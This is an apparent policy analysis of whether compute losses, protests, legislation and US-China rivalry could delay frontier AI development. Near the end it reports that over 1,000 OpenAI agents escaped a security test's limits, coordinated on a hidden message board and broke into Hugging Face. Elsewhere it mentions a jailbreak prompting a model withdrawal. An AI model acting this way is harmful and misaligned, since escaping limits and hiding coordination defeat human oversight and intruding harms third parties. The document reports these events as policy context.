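The 11 GW that a long Texas freeze could delay is about 11 percent of the roughly 100 GW that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2027 and 2028. If compute fell by the same share, the delay would be about a month and a half at the end of 2028. Counting existing data centers and other countries would shorten this estimate. But the delayed buildings would have held the newest chips, which do more computing per gigawatt, and accounting for that would lengthen it.

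### Whether less compute slows progress

A frontier developer that loses computing power can protect its research by serving fewer customers. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and customers in 2025. If it lost 10 percent of the total, it could leave research untouched by cutting the compute for customers by 20 percent. That would reduce the revenue that pays for more chips, so it could not do this for long.

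Developers can also outbid other users. If the world total had been 10 percent lower at the end of 2025, the five in the table could have kept all their compute by raising their share from 38 to 43 percent. This option may not last. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the industry, and use about 80 percent of it within five years. A campaign that removed compute then would take much more of it from frontier developers than the same campaign would today.

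When research does lose compute, it probably slows by less than the share lost. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the pace of AI progress as

pace = productivity × (research compute)^ε

where ε, the research elasticity, measures how strongly progress responds to compute. The model sets ε at one-half, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, and halving it slows research by 29 percent. Its path to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field takes about 18 months. Halving research compute at the start would stretch this to about 22 months, because compute continues to grow in the meantime. At the growth rate in that model, a doubling every six months, the simple formula gives a delay of six months instead of four.

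Better algorithms shorten the delay further, but they don't cancel the loss, because they would have improved without the campaign too. If algorithms make each chip more useful at a continuous rate *a*, the delay becomes −ln(1 − *s*) / (*g* + *a*). For example, if compute grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms make each chip three times as useful every year, losing half the compute would cause a delay of about four months, compared with nine if algorithms didn't improve.

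The cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the task, according to Epoch AI. Campaigns that restrict compute will therefore struggle to keep existing abilities expensive. This trend is weaker evidence about the frontier, where developers need new abilities rather than cheaper versions of old ones.

Better algorithms make up for less of a slowdown in compute if finding them also takes a lot of compute. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. They measure AI progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. In their model, the growth rate of this length is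 proportional to that of compute, so slowing compute growth from 2.5-fold to twofold would slow progress by about a quarter. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, they find that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests.

The seven-year figure shows how much a long slowdown could matter, but it depends on the assumption that AI cannot keep accelerating its own development through better software alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes nearly the opposite, that more capable models greatly speed up research, and the last half of its path takes only about three months. The more research AI can do by itself with a fixed number of chips, the less a campaign gains by blocking new chips.

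### How a short delay could grow

As AI projects get larger, developers have to plan them further ahead. Epoch AI estimates these lead times:

| What a developer has to do | Approximate investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
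| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. On this estimate, the first trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive in about 2035 instead of 2030, even without a campaign.

Long lead times could multiply a local delay if investors wait to see whether one project makes money before they commit to the next. Suppose a developer plans three projects, each ten times as large as the last, and opponents add six months to every one. The third opens 18 months late if the developer can't start each project until the previous one earns money, but six months late if the developer starts all three without waiting.

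So far companies have not waited to build. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 60 GW of data centers under construction in October 2026, and developers had committed to leases years ahead. When Epoch AI estimated the lead times, it expected growth in compute to slow soon, but its later sales data show no statistically significant slowdown since 2024.

Delays that coincide are harder to avoid than the same delays spread over several years. A developer can move a data center campus from Texas to Ohio, but not if both states freeze permits at once. A project that misses its turn for electrical equipment can also lose more time than the freeze lasted, because some major manufacturers have no free capacity for three or four years. The industry loses less than the project does, because another buyer takes the equipment.

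Lenders could turn local opposition into a national slowdown. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that developers who borrow must often arrange the money in advance, so a delay adds interest and can make a deal collapse. If lenders came to expect such delays everywhere, they might charge more for every project, including those that nobody opposes. Higher borrowing costs would slow the growth of computing power. Slowing that growth from 2.5-fold to twofold would delay a tenfold increase by seven times as much as a one-time loss of 10 percent of compute.

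The largest technology companies have so far paid for most of their data centers from their own income, which protects them if lenders pull back. That protection is weakening, because the combined capital spending of the five biggest was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. In August, Epoch AI still considered financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier compute, but technology shares fell sharply three months later.

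## Campaigns to pause frontier AI and competition with China

Campaigners have kept some American police departments from using facial recognition for a year or more, but no campaign has measurably delayed the training or release of a frontier AI model. The clearest delays of 2026 came from organizations with direct power over the models. The US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for 19 days, and Anthropic postponed its next big training run by at least six weeks. People who think a longer pause is impossible usually point to China, whose developers are probably less than a year behind. That argues strongly against the United States pausing alone for several years, but only weakly against a delay of a few months.

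### Bans on police facial recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using facial recognition. Civil liberties groups had warned that the software made mass surveillance easy and misidentified people, especially those with darker skin. In a 2018 test by one of these groups, the ACLU, Amazon's Rekognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police photographs of other people. About two dozen state and local governments restricted the technology between 2019 and 2021.

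Amazon gave in to the campaign in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. It banned police from using Rekognition to match faces for one year, then extended the ban indefinitely. IBM and Microsoft made similar commitments the same week. But Clearview AI, a smaller company, kept selling to police, and its chief executive said in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for them. The campaign changed which companies supplied the police more than it changed whether police could get the software.

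Several governments then backed down, partly because of rising crime.

| Place | Restriction | Time until it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Local police needed the legislature's approval, from July 2021 | 12 months |
| New Orleans | City ban, from December 2020 | 19 months |
| California | No facial recognition in police body cameras, from January 2020 | 36 months |

Police also found ways around the bans that survived. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighboring departments to run facial recognition searches for them. The software kept improving because phone makers, airports and foreign governments were still buying it, so the bans caused almost no delay at the frontier.

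### Calls to pause training

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for at least six months before training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

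The best estimate is that the letter caused no delay. No company announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and released it in December. Musk founded a new AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but the company had released GPT-4 only a month earlier, so this was probably its plan anyway.

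PauseAI, which a Dutch software developer founded in 2023, wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful models. Its protests have usually been small. About 60 people gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 because Google had released a model before publishing the model's safety report. That September an activist went on hunger strike outside the same office, asking DeepMind to say it would pause development if its rivals did. The following January DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. There is no evidence that the hunger strike persuaded him, and his statement doesn't require DeepMind to do anything until everyone else agrees.

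In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The signers ranged from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Again no company changed a training or release date. The statement was about future systems, so companies could ignore it without openly refusing to comply.

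The statements had more influence on legislators. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cited both in a bill that would stop construction of AI data centers until Congress passes an AI safety law. The bill has not become law.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, calls "the corporate death penalty."

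On a broad reading, the ban would make some models already on sale illegal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill would also prohibit systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or help design biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

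Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the bill's supporters, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, did not endorse it. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, two other House members introduced a bill that would create only voluntary guidelines for AI agents, according to Common Dreams.

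*Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. He is due to lead the Senate's health and labor committee, where he can hold hearings on AI, but that committee does not have the bill. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto this one. Campaigners have more allies in Congress than Harrison found in 2023, but passing a law before Trump's term ends in January 2029 would probably require him to change his mind.

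### The models that Anthropic had to withdraw

Trump has usually resisted regulating AI. In the spring of 2026 he delayed an executive order on reporting new models because he did not want to threaten the American lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The version he signed in June explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it had to shut the models down everywhere. The government had never before enforced export controls against an AI model already in use, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) points out. Two weeks later, Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reported.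 Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and both models were back on July 1.

The reasons for the order are still unclear. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that it apparently followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that it was not based on any formal test or threshold. Some people suspected a grudge, because the Department of War had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, according to Just Security. In late June, OpenAI also responded to government pressure by limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted organizations.

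An American official stopped a frontier model worldwide with one letter, without a vote or a public hearing. No AI protest has come close to doing that. The Center for American Progress argues that the government's voluntary system for reviewing models is now voluntary "in name only." *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, similarly describes the system as licensing in practice.

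But the withdrawal was not a success for the campaigns. They had asked for a pause in training, and the order only restricted who could use two finished models. Anthropic remained free to train the next one. There is no sign that officials acted because of protests or petitions, so the models would probably have been withdrawn for the same 19 days without PauseAI. The order did prove to campaigners that the executive branch has an effective veto, which they could use if they persuaded the officials who control it.

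In September the White House returned to voluntary measures. Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term his administration uses for all AI. Six companies have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Neither agreement requires a company to delay a model, although an auditor's findings might lead one to do so.

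### Companies that promised to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow the development of their models, which he called pacing the frontier. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman added that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be." Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026).

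Two months later the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing its models' capabilities about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Most of the period METR studied came before the essay, so the estimate does not prove that Anthropic broke its word, but any slowdown in 2026 started from a much higher speed.

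At the end of November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment first and that no incident had prompted the decision.

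Outside pressure may have contributed. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press the two companies seemed to want public favor and a chance to set their own safety terms. The threat of a law like Sanders's gave them a reason to hurry. But Amodei had worried about these risks for years, so campaigners delayed one company by between zero and six weeks. The delay at the frontier could be smaller, because OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November and has not announced a similar postponement.

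### Whether rivalry with China rules out a pause

The argument that it does has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Chinese developers are close behind American ones.
2. They would not stop if the Americans did.
3. Whoever leads in AI will gain a decisive advantage.
4. Therefore, no American government will accept a delay.

The evidence for the first premise is good. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The real gap may be longer, because these comparisons use released models. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic has three stronger models, from August, September and November, that it has not released.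 Trump told the United Nations that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot." If he is right, the United States has more room for caution than his own argument allows.

China is behind partly because export controls limit its supply of chips, and it has narrowed the gap partly by copying. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

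Distillation makes China a closer follower but also a more dependent one. Suppose the American lead is *L* months, and that during an American pause China keeps advancing at a fraction *k* of its usual speed. China then catches up after

T = L / k

months. With a lead of 6 to 12 months and no dependence (*k* = 1), a complete American halt could last 6 to 12 months before China drew level. If the lack of new American models to copy cut China's speed in half, it could last one to two years. Nobody has measured *k*. It would also matter what exactly the Americans paused, since Chinese companies could keep distilling existing models until they had nearly matched them.

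### Whether China would stop

Nobody knows whether China would stop if the United States did, because no American government has offered to. Berkowitz saw no sign in China of the alarm that had spread among American executives in September. But the Chinese government does delay AI when it sees a reason to. Since August 2023, companies there have had to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment before releasing them. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August. Beijing therefore has the means to slow its companies, but these rules mainly protect the Communist Party's control of information and do not limit how capable a model can be, so they are not evidence that it wants to.

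At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree*). Neither measure limits AI development. That same week, Altman and Amodei asked the United Nations for global cooperation on AI, while Trump denounced what he called a "globalist scheme to control" it.

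An agreement to pause would also be hard to verify. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each. At a typical efficiency of 40 percent, about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips could perform that many operations in three months. This is 0.2 percent of the 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025, and a twentieth of what smugglers had brought into China by then. A country could hide that many chips more easily than a missile field. However, the experiments that come before a training run need far more computing, so large-scale cheating would be harder to hide than a single run.

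In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting model performance instead. AI companies would agree on a minimum pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and would not train models below it until they could monitor and understand their models well enough. Inspectors would not have to count chips, but they would need access to each company's unreleased models, which China and the United States are unlikely to grant each other soon.

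### Whether a lead is decisive

Trump's version of the third premise is that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." So far a lead of several months has not given the United States that kind of advantage, and Chinese developers have stayed close behind for years. A lead could become more valuable if AI takes over most AI research, since the country that reached that point first might pull further ahead every month. METR found that AI is already speeding up research, which makes this more plausible, and it found no bottleneck that would clearly stop the acceleration.

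But developers are also most likely to lose control of their models when a lead matters most, because the models would be changing faster than people could test them. A government that believes the premise therefore has reason to fear its own AI as well as its rival's.

The American government also has not always acted as if every month of its lead over China mattered. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. He probably would not have accepted that deal if he thought that a slightly smaller lead meant defeat.

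The conclusion is too strong. In June 2026 the US government blocked two of the country's best models and restricted a third, although *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (Stratfor, 2026) warned that such moves could hand China a victory. Rivalry was even part of the motive, since export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners. A more defensible conclusion is that no American government is likely to halt frontier training for longer than the country's lead over China unless China stops too. Earlier rivalries over airliners and weapons support this.

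### Spending the lead

Amodei accepts most of the argument about rivalry with China but still wants a slowdown. He proposes that American companies slow down by no more than their lead, so that they have time for safety work without falling behind. He estimates the lead at 6 to 12 months, so a six-week delay across the whole industry would use up roughly 12 to 23 percent of it.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks that is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland 2026), he argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause first, to show that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The American lead would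 shrink during the negotiations, which would give China a reason to prolong them, but the plan would finally test whether China would stop.

Such a deal depends on both governments fearing a loss of control over AI more than they fear each other. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) described AI as a shared risk but said competition overshadows it. China's official AI safety framework of September 2025 also lists loss of control as a danger. In Grace's game, rivals can both hold back if they fear that danger enough, but neither government has yet said it is that large.

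### What could change the politics

A serious accident is the most plausible trigger for a long delay, and a small one has already had some effect. In July 2026 more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a security test, coordinated on a hidden message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sanders and Casar cited the episode when they announced their bill in September, and the executives' promises to slow down came nine days later. By December, however, the political response consisted of hearings, voluntary commitments and a stalled bill. An accident that killed people or shut down a power grid would create much more pressure. Even then, past cases only moderately support expecting a long delay, because accidents have mattered most where opponents already had a veto point. The June order shows that the president has one, but his opponents do not control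 it.

Large job losses could bring many more people into these campaigns. According to Axios' *The new existential threat to AI*, 52 percent of Americans in a Pew poll were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 percent in 2021, and young adults had turned against it mainly because they feared for their jobs. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports another poll, in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. But worried workers may not ask for a pause in AI training. Dockworkers won limits on automation in their own ports and left engineers free to improve the cranes, and office workers might likewise settle for limits on how employers use AI. The evidence here is weak because no country has yet lost jobs to AI on the scale that Sanders predicts.

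Events could also make a pause harder to win. If a Chinese model clearly overtook the American ones, the United States would no longer have the lead that Amodei wants to use, and supporters of a pause would have to persuade voters to accept staying behind China. An accident in China might help them more than one in the United States, because it would give the Chinese government its own reason to negotiate.
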